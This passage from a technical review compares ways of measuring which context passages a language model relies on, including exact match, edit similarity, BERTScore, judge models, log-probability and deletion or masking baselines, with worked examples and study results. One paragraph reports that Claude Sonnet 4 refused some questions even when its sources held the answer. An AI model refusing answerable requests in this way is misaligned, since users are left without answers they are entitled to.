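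### When the greedy output flips

Exact match is 1 if the new answer is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. Under greedy decoding, a source's leave-one-out score is therefore 1 if altering it changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ questions, the flip rate is the share of answers that change:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,y_j' \neq y_j\,],$$

where $y_j$ is the original answer to question $j$ and $y_j'$ is the answer after the alteration.

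A flip rate is easy to interpret. A rate of 12% means that 12 users in 100 would have read a different answer. For a single answer, however, exact match only separates the sources whose ablation changes the answer from those whose ablation doesn't. It doesn't rank the sources within either group.

It also misses real changes. If deleting a passage lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.85, "Paris" is still the greedy output and the passage scores 0. But if the deployed model draws its tokens at random, the share of other answers has tripled, from 5% to 15%. (This is one reason why Yang and colleagues found flip rates less sensitive than measures based on probabilities.)

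Near a tie, the opposite happens and a tiny change produces the maximum score. In this invented example, "Lyon" is close behind "Paris" from the start:

| Context | "Paris" | "Lyon" | Drop for "Paris" (nats) | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.50 | 0.42 | – | – |
| Passage A deleted | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Passage B deleted | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1 |

Passage A matters twice as much as passage B to the probability of "Paris", but only deleting B flips the answer. The greedy output depends on the margin between the two leading candidates, $\ln p(\text{Paris}) - \ln p(\text{Lyon})$. Deleting A raises the margin from 0.17 to 0.29, because the probability of "Lyon" falls by a larger factor than that of "Paris". Deleting B lowers the margin to −0.04, which puts "Lyon" ahead. An analyst who can see the probabilities should report the margin with every flip, since a harmless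 edit could easily reverse a flip at −0.04.

### How one early token changes the rest

Longer answers contain many points where two tokens are almost equally probable, and the model's choice at each one affects every later token. Suppose the original answer is "The bridge opened in 1932 after nine years of construction", and "It" was almost as probable a first word as "The". Deleting an irrelevant passage makes "It" slightly more probable than "The", and the model writes "It took nine years to build and opened in 1932." Exact match falls to 0 although both facts are still there. Fixed-answer scoring would have shown a small drop at the first token and probably little else.

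Sometimes the new answer also makes different factual claims. If a model begins with "Yes" or "No" and then justifies its choice, and the two are nearly tied, a small effect from the ablation can flip the first token and replace the whole argument. The answer has changed, but all the new text may result from that one close decision.

Exact match becomes less useful as answers get longer. If a harmless edit had a 1% chance of changing each token, independently of the others, a 100-token answer would stay unchanged only 37% of the time. Most sources would then score 1 whether or not they mattered. For a factual claim, an auditor can avoid much of this problem by comparing only the value, such as the year, as Abbas and colleagues do.

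### Log-likelihood, exact match and edit similarity in code completion

Huo and colleagues compared three target quantities for deciding which code fragments to keep in a prompt. One was the log-likelihood of the correct completion, under fixed-answer scoring. The others had the model write a completion and compared it with the correct one by exact match or by edit similarity, which is

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}.$$

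The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Unlike exact match, edit similarity gives partial credit when the texts are similar but not identical.

Huo and colleagues used the resulting scores to train a model to filter fragments, then tested its completions. The completions were exactly right 58.1% of the time with exact match as the target and 59.0% with edit similarity. Log-likelihood did better than either. They attribute this to two problems: exact match is insensitive to small improvements, and both targets computed from generated text fluctuate because a small change in context can redirect the greedy output. They didn't measure the fluctuation separately.

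The comparison shows which target made the better training signal, not which one best describes reliance. Huo and colleagues use log-likelihood only to propose promising combinations of fragments. They then have the model write a completion with each combination and keep the one whose completion is most similar to the correct one.

When Huo and colleagues skipped this check and selected fragments by the sign of their estimated Shapley values, the smallest model's exact matches on single lines fell from 61.3% to 38.5%, below the 43.1% it got without any retrieved code. Fragments that seemed to support the correct completion had evidently made the generated one worse. Some of the drop may come from the formula they used instead of running the model on combinations of fragments, so the figures don't isolate the gap between fixed-answer scoring and generation. But they do show that a high fixed-answer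 score may not carry over to the output.

### Do two answers mean the same thing?

Edit similarity compares spelling, so it can be badly wrong about meaning. Take the original answer "The bridge opened in 1932." and two new ones:

| New answer | Exact match | Edit similarity | Same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1982. | 0 | 0.96 | No |
| It opened in 1932. | 0 | 0.62 | Yes |

The false answer looks almost identical, while the true one looks quite different. Analysts can avoid this problem with code by running it. For whole functions, Huo and colleagues use unit tests, which accept any code that behaves correctly, however it is written. Ordinary prose has no such test, so analysts rely on four main substitutes.

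**Embedding similarity** is the cosine measure that Bogdan and colleagues used to filter redrawn sentences. It is fast and usually tolerates rewording, but it can fail to detect a changed number, such as 20 bits instead of 19. An answer with a changed year may even score higher than a correct answer in unfamiliar words.

**BERTScore** compares the answers token by token. A language model gives each token an embedding that reflects its surroundings, and each token is then paired with its closest match in the other answer. If $u_s$ and $v_t$ are the embeddings of the tokens in the new and original answers, which have $m$ and $n$ tokens, then

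$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\max_t \cos(u_s, v_t), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\max_s \cos(u_s, v_t), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a ten-token answer changes only in its year, which is the substance of its claim. If the two years have a cosine similarity of 0.80 and the other nine tokens match perfectly, the score is 0.98, because the year counts for only a tenth of it. A faithful rewording whose tokens match at 0.85 on average scores lower, at 0.85. (Both similarities are invented, and in practice the changed year would also slightly alter the other embeddings.)

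**Entailment models** predict whether one sentence follows from another. They should handle the changed year better, since a bridge that opened in 1932 didn't open in 1982. They typically have difficulty with answers that are equivalent in practice but not in logic. "It opened in March 1932" implies "It opened in 1932", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a test that requires entailment in both directions may count this as a change. A short answer like "Paris" isn't a statement that can follow from anything, so the analyst has to combine it with the question first.

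**Language-model judges** compare the two answers for agreement or grade each one for quality. The prompt can specify that the year matters and the wording doesn't, but the wording may still affect the judgment.

The choice also matters when researchers evaluate attribution methods. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) deletes the highest-ranked segments of a context and measures both the drop in the original response's average log-likelihood and the BERTScore of a regenerated response. A lower BERTScore counts as evidence of a better ranking. This interpretation is reasonable if the new response differs because it lost a fact. But deleting a segment that mainly shaped the phrasing would also lower the score, while deleting one that supplied a single date might hardly change it.

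### Six ways to turn an answer into a number

The broadest comparison of these targets comes from Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. They call a function that turns an output text into a number a scalarizer, and they tested six:

| Scalarizer | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | The original answer's average log-probability per token, under fixed-answer scoring |
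| Sim | The cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings |
| BERT | The BERTScore of the two answers |
| BART | How probable a separate model finds the original answer after reading the new one |
| SUMM | Nearly the same as BART, but with log-odds |
| Log NLI | The log-odds that the two answers entail each other |

Of the six scalarizers, only Log Prob needs probabilities from the model under study; the other five need only the new text. An auditor who uses a model through a commercial service often can't get these probabilities. Even a service that returns them for the few most probable tokens may not be enough, because the original token can become too improbable to be included after an alteration.

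Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested models that are small and old by today's standards. DistilBart (306 million parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion) summarised news articles, 100 from each of two collections. Flan-T5-Large (770 million) answered 200 questions about single paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The researchers scored the sentences of each input, then split the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scored those.

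Different scalarizers often ranked the parts of the input differently. The BERT and SUMM rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.75 on DistilBart's news summaries and 0.83 on SQuAD. Sim and BERT gave very similar rankings, as did BART and SUMM. Log Prob's rankings were unlike those of any of the five text-based measures.

BART and SUMM used the same underlying model, which helps explain why they agreed. BERT and Log NLI also shared a model, partly because the researchers wanted to see whether that would make them agree, but they didn't. BERT matches tokens and Log NLI tests entailment, which are different operations even when the same network does both.

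How much two scalarizers agree also depends on the similarity measure. BERT and SUMM agreed more on SQuAD than on news summaries by Spearman's correlation, but more on the summaries by the cosine similarity of their scores (0.96, against 0.82 on SQuAD). Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, while Spearman's correlation gives every rank the same weight, so the two scalarizers probably agreed about the few parts of an article that mattered most and disagreed about the order of the rest.

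### Which scalarizer carries over to the others?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then tested whether a ranking made with one scalarizer also performed well when evaluated with another. They removed the highest-ranked parts of the input, a few percent of the tokens at a time, and plotted how far the output's BERTScore, log-probability and BARTScore fell. A steeper fall means the ranking was better at placing the most important parts first.

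Rankings usually did best when the same scalarizer was used to produce and evaluate them, at least when the evaluation used Log Prob or BARTScore. Log Prob's rankings, however, did well under all three evaluation scalarizers, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it whenever the probabilities are available. Among the text-only scalarizers, BERT came closest to reproducing Log Prob's results on the news summaries, though SUMM was about as close on SQuAD.

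They don't say why Log Prob carried over so well. A likely reason is that the probability of the original answer starts to change before the greedy output does. Log Prob can therefore distinguish between parts of the input whose removal leaves the output text unchanged, while a text-only score is the same for all of them.

People, by contrast, preferred BERT to Log Prob. The researchers showed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company news articles with the important parts highlighted, and asked which highlighting better explained how the model had produced its summary. Depending on the attribution method, 55% to 60% chose BERT, 34% to 35% chose Log Prob, and the rest saw no difference. But as Monteiro Paes and colleagues also point out, readers can only judge whether the highlighted text looks like a sensible basis for the summary, and the model may have relied on something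 else.

These results tentatively support log-probability as a default for ranking sources. They come from three models that mostly summarised or copied from short texts, so they may not hold for current models, which write longer answers, refuse some questions and can answer far more questions without the context.

### A judge that changed its mind over wording

*MaxShapley* gives an example of a judge scoring two similar answers very differently. The question was whether Connie May Fowler, an American writer, was a memoirist. The model answered once from four relevant sources and once from those four plus an irrelevant one. Both answers said that she was and named the same two memoirs. In all ten runs, the judge gave the first answer 0.3 out of 1 and the second 1.0.

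If the five sources were the full context, the irrelevant one would have a leave-one-out score of

$$1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7.$$

A source that changed only the answer's phrasing could look like the main reason for the answer's quality. Running the judge again doesn't help, because it makes the same error every time. A better check is to paraphrase the original answer several times and see how much the judge's scores vary. If they range from 0.3 to 1.0, phrasing alone could produce a reliance score of 0.7, so that score isn't evidence that the source mattered.

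The remedy in *MaxShapley* is its key-point method, which needs no regenerated answers. In full, it has four steps:

1. A language model breaks the answer into key points. Asked what government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, for instance, the answer has two: Shirley Temple played the part, and she later served as Chief of Protocol of the United States.
2. The language model rates how well each source supports each key point, from 0 for no support to 1 for complete support.
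3. For any set of sources $S$, the value of a key point is the highest rating that any source in the set received for it. The value of the whole set is
$$v(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} r_{ij},$$
where $r_{ij}$ is the rating of source $i$ on key point $j$ and $w_j$ is the key point's weight.
4. Simple arithmetic then gives the exact Shapley values.

The last step works because the maximum makes the credit easy to divide. Suppose three sources have ratings of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 on one key point. All three cover the first 0.3, so each gets 0.1. Two cover the next 0.4, so each gets 0.2. Only the highest-rated source covers the last 0.3, so it gets all of that credit. The Shapley values are therefore 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to the maximum rating of 1.0.

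The paper tested this on about 100 questions from each of three datasets, with six sources per question. Two people had labelled which sources were relevant. The method's overlap with their labels was above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it used less than 6% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values from regenerated answers. On two of the datasets it agreed with the labels better than the exact values did, although the judge used to compute those values could see a reference answer when there was one. The paper suggests that unstable judging of whole answers contributed to this.

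Smaller judgements can still go wrong. In a test on 30 questions from one dataset, putting the relevant sources first instead of shuffling the sources raised agreement with human labels by 0.12, so the experiments used shuffled sources. Skipping the step that removes repetitive key points changed agreement by 0.02 to 0.13, depending on the dataset.

The remedy doesn't measure reliance, though, because it rates whether a source supports the answer without altering the context to test whether the model needed that source. A passage that names Paris gets full credit even if the model answered "Paris" from memory. The support check that Abbas and colleagues tested has the same weakness. Key points suit the paper's proposed use, which is paying publishers whose pages support an answer. An auditor could still use the first step to compare the original and regenerated answers one key point at a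 time.

### How much would the answer have varied anyway?

So far, the model has always output its most probable token. Many deployed systems sample tokens instead, so one regenerated answer isn't enough to tell whether the alteration or chance caused the difference.

Repeated samples can. The analyst has the model answer $k$ times from the full context and $k$ times from the altered one, and records the share of answers that agree with the original in each case, $a$ and $a_i$. The reliance score is $a - a_i$, with a standard error of

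$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a) + a_i(1-a_i)}{k}}.$$

Sampling detects the change that greedy decoding missed, but it requires many more model runs. If deleting a passage lowers the share of "Paris" answers from 0.95 to 0.85, the difference is 0.10. With twenty samples per context, the standard error of that difference is 0.09, so it could easily be chance. It takes about 70 samples per context to make the difference twice its standard error. Scoring ten passages at that rate would require 770 generated answers, counting those for the full context, compared with eleven runs for fixed-answer scoring.

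Rare answers require many more samples, and they are often the ones that prompt an audit. Suppose a model gives a false answer 3% of the time, and deleting a passage halves that to 1.5%. Detecting the change to the same standard takes about 780 samples per context. Fixed-answer scoring can measure the same halving, a drop of 0.69 nats, from one run on each context, provided the analyst scores the exact wording in which the false answer appears.

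Semantic scores need a similar correction. If answers sampled from the altered context have an average similarity of 0.86 to those from the full context, the raw difference of 0.14 looks like an effect of the source. But answers sampled from the full context may have an average similarity of only 0.90 to one another. Write $s(A, B)$ for the average similarity between an answer sampled from context $A$ and a separate one sampled from context $B$. The score is then

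$$R_i = s(C, C) - s(C, C_i^{b}) = 0.90 - 0.86 = 0.04.$$

This score can be negative even when the source affected the answers. Suppose the model, given the full context, names one city 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and deleting a passage makes it always name the first. Two answers from the full context agree 52% of the time, while one answer from the full context and one from the shortened context agree 60% of the time, so the score is −0.08. The model sometimes named the second city because of the passage, but the negative sign only shows that deleting it moved the answers towards the most common original one. Analysts should look at the distribution of answers as well as the average.

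Small fluctuations can remain even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model pick its most probable token. In the *MaxShapley* experiments, several methods gave tiny positive scores to irrelevant sources at this setting, which made the order of the lowest-ranked sources unstable. The researchers set all scores below 0.05 to zero for those methods, which in one case raised the rank correlation between two methods by 0.11.

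### What the new answer reveals

Regeneration is worth its extra cost when the auditor needs to know what would have replaced the original answer. Suppose deleting a passage lowers the probability of the answer "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.05. Fixed-answer scoring gives 2.89 nats, and that one number fits several outcomes:

- The model writes "The capital is Paris." The passage affected the phrasing, and the fact survives without it.
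- The model writes "Lyon." Without the passage, the user would have received a different claim.
- The model says that the documents don't contain the answer, although it may still know the fact.

A question can also have several correct answers. A model asked to name a city that has hosted the Summer Olympics might say "Paris" with a passage and "London" without it. A judge that grades correctness would score no change, while one that checks agreement would score a complete change. The passage determined which city the model named but not whether it answered correctly. The exact Shapley values in *MaxShapley* come from a judge that grades correctness. An audit of where an answer came from should instead compare the new answer with the original, even if the original was false.

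Regeneration also avoids scoring later parts of an answer when the model has already been given the earlier parts. In the earlier bridge example, the passage got almost no credit for the bridge's age because fixed-answer scoring gave the model the opening date. If the model answers again without the passage, it might write that the bridge opened in 1937 and was 45 years old in 1982. Both sentences change, so the auditor can see that the age depended on the passage through the date.

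Auditors should count refusals separately from changed answers. A refusal such as "The documents don't say when the bridge opened" repeats most of the words in the original answer, so it may score as fairly similar on embedding similarity or BERTScore, while exact match scores it the same as any false answer. The refusal may also have little to do with the missing source. *MaxShapley* instructed its models not to fill gaps in the sources from memory, and Claude Sonnet 4 applied this so strictly that it refused some questions even when the sources contained enough information to answer them. With such a model, a small change to the context could cause a refusal without removing any evidence. Auditors should therefore also check how often the model refuses when given the full context.

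## How do these choices reorder the sources that look relied upon?

An invented example shows how much the order can change. A user asks when a bridge opened, and the model answers "It opened in 1932." Of the three passages in its context, A and B give the year, and C is long and irrelevant. With the full context, the token "1932" has a probability of 0.90. The table shows its probability after an analyst alters each passage in turn, and the brackets give the reliance score in nats.

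| Ablation baseline | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.80 (0.12) | 0.85 (0.06) | 0.88 (0.02) | A, B, C |
| Crude mask | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.25) | 0.45 (0.69) | C, A, B |
| 1932 changed to 1947 | 0.40 (0.81) | 0.30 (1.10) | 0.90 (0) | B, A, C |
| Paraphrase | 0.89 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.18) | 0.90 (0) | B, A, C |

Each passage ranks first in at least one row, although the model, question and answer stay the same. The crude mask and the false year produce opposite rankings, with a Spearman correlation of −1.

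### Why the baselines disagree

C comes first under the crude mask because it is long. If the mask replaces embeddings with an average, for example, masking C does the most damage because it replaces the most tokens. Masking irrelevant text of the same length as each source would reveal this. Suppose that this control lowers the probability to 0.75 for text as long as A or B, and to 0.45 for text as long as C. Subtracting the control drops from the drops for the sources leaves 0.22 for A, 0.07 for B and 0 for C, which is the same order as deletion gives.

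Better masks may not need this correction. When Yan and colleagues masked quotes with blank tokens or black images of the same size, the leave-one-out scores were barely correlated with quote size (0.09). Blocking attention in every layer should also rank sources much as deletion does, since Liaw and colleagues show that it amounts to deletion with the other tokens' positions unchanged.

With the false year, B overtakes A because of the new text. Splitting each score into the effect of losing the old passage and the effect of adding the edited one gives:

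| Passage | Loss of the old text | Effect of the new text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.06 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

The edit makes A and B contradict each other, and the false year has more influence in B than in A. This may be because B is closer to the question or states the year more directly, but neither reason would show that B contributed more to the original answer. C's score of 0 isn't a measurement, because C has no year to replace and the edit leaves it unchanged.

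B also ranks first under paraphrasing, but for a different reason. Paraphrasing B lowers the probability of "1932" to 0.75, while deleting B lowers it only to 0.85. The paraphrase may have blurred the fact, for instance by saying that builders finished the bridge in 1932 without saying when it opened, so the score doesn't show that the answer depended on B's wording. Because the two B-A-C orders have different causes, their agreement is not evidence that B mattered most.

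### Changing the target as well

Now suppose the analyst deletes each passage in turn and has the model answer again. Deleting A or B doesn't change the greedy output, but deleting C changes it to "The bridge opened in 1932." Under exact match, C scores 1 and A and B score 0. Under a semantic score, all three score 0.

As in the earlier bridge example, the change in wording could come from a near tie at the first word. With the full context, "It" might have a probability of 0.50 and "The" 0.46. Deleting C might change these to 0.45 and 0.49 but would hardly affect the year.

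The same near tie can affect fixed-answer scoring if the analyst scores the whole answer. Deleting C lowers the log-probability of "It" by 0.11 nats, which raises C's total to 0.13. If deleting A or B affects only the year, their scores stay at 0.12 and 0.06, and C comes first. The baseline is still deletion and the target is still a log-probability, but the score now covers four words instead of one.

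To fill in the other baselines, suppose that "It" remains the most probable first word after every other edit. Suppose also that 1947 has a probability of 0.55 when A contains it and 0.65 when B does, and that after the other edits no rival year rises above 0.10. The orders are then:

| Baseline | Log-probability of the year | Exact match | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A, B, C | C, then A and B tied | All tied at 0 |
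| Crude mask | C, A, B | All tied at 0 | All tied at 0 |
| False year | B, A, C | A and B tied, then C | A and B tied, then C |
| Paraphrase | B, A, C | All tied at 0 | All tied at 0 |

The semantic score distinguishes the passages only when the baseline is a false year. Masking C lowers the probability of "1932" to 0.45, but "1932" is still the most likely answer because the remaining probability is spread over many alternatives. Putting the false year in A lowers the probability of "1932" to 0.40 and makes "1947" the most likely answer. The two drops are similar in size, but only in the second does most of the lost probability go to one alternative. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence against reliance after a deletion or a mask than after an edit that supports a specific alternative.

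The ties come from greedy decoding. If the model samples many answers and the analyst counts how often they give 1932, the sources will rank in nearly the same order as in the log-probability column, as long as the first words of the answer don't affect the year.

### What the single deletions missed

Deleting A and B together lowers the probability of "1932" to 0.15, for a score of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ nats. Their separate scores add up to less than 0.2. Each passage scored low because the other still supplied the year. Dividing the joint drop with the Shapley formula, while C stays in the context, gives 0.93 to A and 0.87 to B. The order is still A, B, C, but an auditor with a threshold of 0.5 nats would now count A and B as sources of the answer instead of dismissing all three passages. (The order of Shapley values can itself depend on the probability scale, as an earlier example showed.)

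Jain and Vedam deleted passages separately and together for 51 HotpotQA questions where the search had found at least two passages of the reference evidence. They scored each new answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer. Deleting one passage lowered the score by 0.205 on average and deleting the other lowered it by 0.186, but deleting both lowered it by 0.493. For seven questions, the score fell only when both passages were deleted. One of these questions asked for the name of a book series. The model still answered correctly when either the article on *Animorphs* or the one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles* was deleted, but it named a different series when both were.

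Results from Abbas and colleagues support the same conclusion. They tested how well deletion scores distinguish between claims from the context and claims from memory. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen claim from the context scores higher than one from memory, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across six models, deleting one passage gave values between 0.541 and 0.667, while deleting the whole context gave 0.619 to 0.751. Redundant passages would explain some of this gap, although deleting the whole context also changes the prompt much more.

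ContextCite, which uses random halves of the context, did not score higher than leave-one-out in the one case tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 altered contexts for each claim, it scored 0.507, against 0.541 for leave-one-out on the same claims. Its uncertainty interval ran from 0.413 to 0.605, so we can't tell from this test which method was better.

The number of sources removed can also decide which method appears to rank sources better. Trinh and colleagues compared AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, with ContextCite on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of questions from web searches. They deleted each method's highest-ranked sources and measured how much the original answer's log-probability fell.

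| Dataset and model | Top source deleted: AttriBoT | Top source deleted: ContextCite | Top five deleted: AttriBoT | Top five deleted: ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, Llama 3 8B | 49.9 | 47.5 | 96.3 | 103.0 |
| MS MARCO, Qwen3 8B | 67.7 | 64.4 | 123.4 | 130.2 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B | 34.2 | 34.1 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3 8B | 92.7 | 92.1 | 143.0 | 144.5 |

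AttriBoT led in all four cases when one source was missing, and ContextCite led in all four when five were missing. Some of the margins are tiny, but redundancy would produce this pattern. ContextCite gives copies of a fact some of the credit they lose under leave-one-out, so its top five sources are more likely to include all the copies.

### The bandit study

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* evaluates the same rankings with two targets. It ranks the sentences of a context with a method from the theory of bandits, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines in few plays. For each question, the method:

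1. starts with an uncertain estimate of every sentence's weight,
2. draws a random weight for each sentence from the range it currently considers plausible,
3. keeps the sentences whose drawn weights are positive and deletes the rest,
4. measures the original answer's average log-probability per token in that context, and
5. updates its estimates and repeats.

ContextCite gives every sentence an even chance of being kept in each run, whereas the bandit method increasingly keeps sentences that have seemed useful in earlier runs. The experiments compared the bandit method with ContextCite and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, TyDi QA and a collection of news articles to summarise, and each method could usually run the model 40 times per example.

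The researchers then deleted the one, three or five sentences that each method ranked highest and applied the two tests described earlier. A better ranking gives a larger drop in log-probability and a lower BERTScore.

The two targets favoured the same method in 49 of 54 comparisons between pairs of methods. The comparisons covered three methods, two models, three datasets and three numbers of deleted sentences. In four, the targets favoured different methods, and in one the log-probability drops were equal. Three of the four reversals were between SHAP and ContextCite with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. Two more reversals appeared on HotpotQA with Llama when the limit rose to 100 runs. The table shows an example of each kind.

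| Test | Method | Log-probability drop | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 40 runs, top sentence deleted | SHAP | 0.628 | 0.504 |
| | ContextCite | 0.541 | 0.490 |
| Llama, 100 runs, top five deleted | SHAP | 0.747 | 0.422 |
| | Bandit method | 0.730 | 0.404 |

In both tests, deleting SHAP's choices made the original answer less probable, while deleting the other method's choices made the new answer differ more from the original. The paper doesn't explain why, but the invented example suggests a possible reason. One deletion can greatly lower the original answer's probability and still leave it the most probable answer, while another can lower it less but change the answer because an alternative was almost as probable. Some of the larger changes may also be only rephrasings.

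The differences are small, and the tables have no error bars. The paper also lists 10,000 examples per dataset in one place and 1,000 in another. ContextCite used the logit of the answer's probability and ran on a local machine, while the other two methods used log-probabilities from a commercial service, so ContextCite and SHAP differ in more than their ranking method.

The study uses both targets to evaluate rankings already produced with log-probability or its logit. It therefore shows that the choice of target can change which ranking looks best, but it doesn't rank the sentences by BERTScore and compare that order with the original one.

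Its results also show that too few runs can reorder sources even when the baseline and target stay the same. With Llama on HotpotQA, deleting SHAP's top sentence lowered the log-probability by 0.265 when SHAP had used 20 runs and by 0.475 when it had used 40, so the top sentence must have changed for many of the questions. In a separate test on 200 questions, the bandit method ranked a sentence that people had marked as evidence first on 78% of questions and SHAP on 68%, so their top sentences must have differed on at least a tenth of the questions. Before using a subset method to compare baselines, an auditor should repeat the method with new random contexts to see how much the order changes by chance.

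### Direct comparisons of targets

Monteiro Paes and colleagues came closer to a direct test in their scalarizer experiment, where they ranked the same text separately for each target. These rankings often differed. Nguyen ranked prompt tokens by three versions of one token's score, and those rankings also differed, but they came from gradients rather than from removing passages.

*MaxShapley* uses Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the source ranking from its key-point method with the one from exact Shapley values for regenerated answers. For rankings without ties, $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Agreement was strong on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions need several documents, and weaker on MS MARCO, whose sources are less carefully selected. Strong agreement is easier to achieve when sources are clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, because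 most pairs then have an obvious order.

Human judgement gives another order. On document questions with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Yan and colleagues ranked quotes by how similar their text or images were to the answer, and separately by leave-one-out. The similarity ranking agreed better with the evidence people had marked (AUROC 0.763 against 0.721). But hiding its top two quotes lowered the answer's log-probability less than hiding the top two from leave-one-out. The drops were 0.216 and 0.368 nats per token larger than the drop from hiding random quotes. People mark passages that support an answer, including ones the model didn't need.

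The same problem occurs when researchers score training examples instead of passages. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compares rankings based on different measures of a model's performance, such as accuracy and recall. On some datasets, the rankings correlated only weakly by both Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients.

### How thin the evidence on baselines is

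There is much less direct evidence on how the choice of baseline reorders sources. A direct test would take many answers, rank the same passages for each one by deletion, masking, replacement and paraphrase, and report how well the rankings agree. Published comparisons mostly report averages or the quality of each ranking instead.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *The Laws of Context Allocation*. They built contexts in which two chosen documents contained different correct answers and some of the other documents could substitute for the chosen ones. They then ranked the documents by fixed-answer scoring and measured what share of the correct answers the top-ranked documents contained. Compared with a random ranking, this share was 14.4 percentage points higher with deletion, 13.4 points higher when each document was replaced with neutral text of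 the same length, and 10.5 points higher with ContextCite.

Deletion and neutral replacement also gave similar results as the context grew. For each 1% increase in the number of documents, the measured use of documents fell by about 0.10% with deletion and 0.11% with replacement. Liu and colleagues conclude that the shift in later text doesn't drive deletion scores. The results are similar on average, but two rankings can score equally well and still disagree. In the bridge example, the orders A-B-C and B-A-C both put the two passages that give the year in the top two, so this kind of test would score them equally even though they rank different passages first.

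Source rankings also depend on which other documents are in the context. When the added documents were about unrelated subjects, a simple keyword search ranked the documents with answers almost perfectly and did better than deletion. When they were on the right subject but contained no answer, the keyword search did no better than chance in contexts of three documents, while deletion remained accurate. Several methods may therefore agree in a study only because its irrelevant passages were easy to recognise.

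Jain and Vedam applied deletion and replacement to the same single passage for each question, so they couldn't compare how the two methods rank passages. Their results with GPT-5.2 hint that which baseline looks more harmful depends on the target quantity. Of 100 answers, 48 were correct after deletion and 49 after replacement, so deletion looked slightly more harmful. But of the passages the model reported using, the share that belonged to the reference evidence was 0.575 after deletion and 0.533 after replacement, so replacement looked more harmful by that measure. A replacement gives the model another irrelevant passage that it can report using. Both differences are small, and the first amounts to a single question.

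In another of their tests, Qwen-3 8B answered 35.4% of questions correctly whether the replacement passage was random, similar to the question or similar to the original passage. The test covered about 99 questions for each kind of replacement, and the three kinds could still have affected individual questions differently despite the equal averages.

Tests on tokens give clearer reversals. In Basu and Chakraborty's small GPT-2 test, gradient-based explanations had a lower win rate than attention-based ones with deletion (52.8% against 59.8%) but a higher one with mask tokens (22.0% against 12.9%). This result and the five cases in their main experiment where deletion and infill fell on opposite sides of the 55% threshold show that the baseline can change which explanation looks better. They don't show how often it would change the order of retrieved passages.

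Measuring how much these choices reorder the sources for a particular answer takes little compute. With fixed-answer scoring, applying four baselines to each of ten passages takes 41 model runs, including one with the full context, plus the runs for control edits.

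## Which baseline and target suit which question about an answer's origin?

When baselines and targets rank the sources differently, researchers need answers whose origin they already know, because comparing the rankings with one another can't show which is right. They have tried to create such answers by editing facts in the passages, leaving a model only one place to find a fact, fine-tuning it on chosen documents, and choosing documents that were probably in its training data.

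### Ten methods tested on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues used their replacement protocol to label claims as contextual or parametric, then tested how well ten scores reproduced the labels. Their measure was again AUROC, the share of contextual–parametric pairs that a score orders correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The table shows averages over six models. The researchers recomputed the quantity behind each method instead of running the published software, except in a separate run of ContextCite.

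| What the score measures | Number of methods | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the disputed token when the whole context is removed | 2 | 0.79 |
| The same change over the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| Contribution of individual passages | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 1 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood margin between memory and evidence | 1 | 0.46 |

One of the two best scores uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

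$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The score is the entropy at the disputed value without the context minus the entropy with it. Suppose a model without the context spreads its probability evenly over twenty candidate years, so that $H = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$. With the context, it puts almost all its probability on one year, and $H$ is close to 0. The score is then about 3.0, which suggests that the context supplied the year. If the model already put almost all its probability on that year without the context, the score is close to 0. The other method, the Jensen–Shannon divergence at the same token, did equally well.

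The choice of statistic mattered less than what the researchers removed and where they measured. The change in the value's log-probability, which is ordinary fixed-answer scoring on one token, averaged about 0.77. Leave-one-out averaged 0.61, probably because other passages may repeat the fact and a whole-sentence score also reflects the wording.

The researchers knew which token to score because they had chosen it. When they scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and took the highest result, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. An auditor can avoid this loss when checking a particular claim, but not when scanning whole answers.

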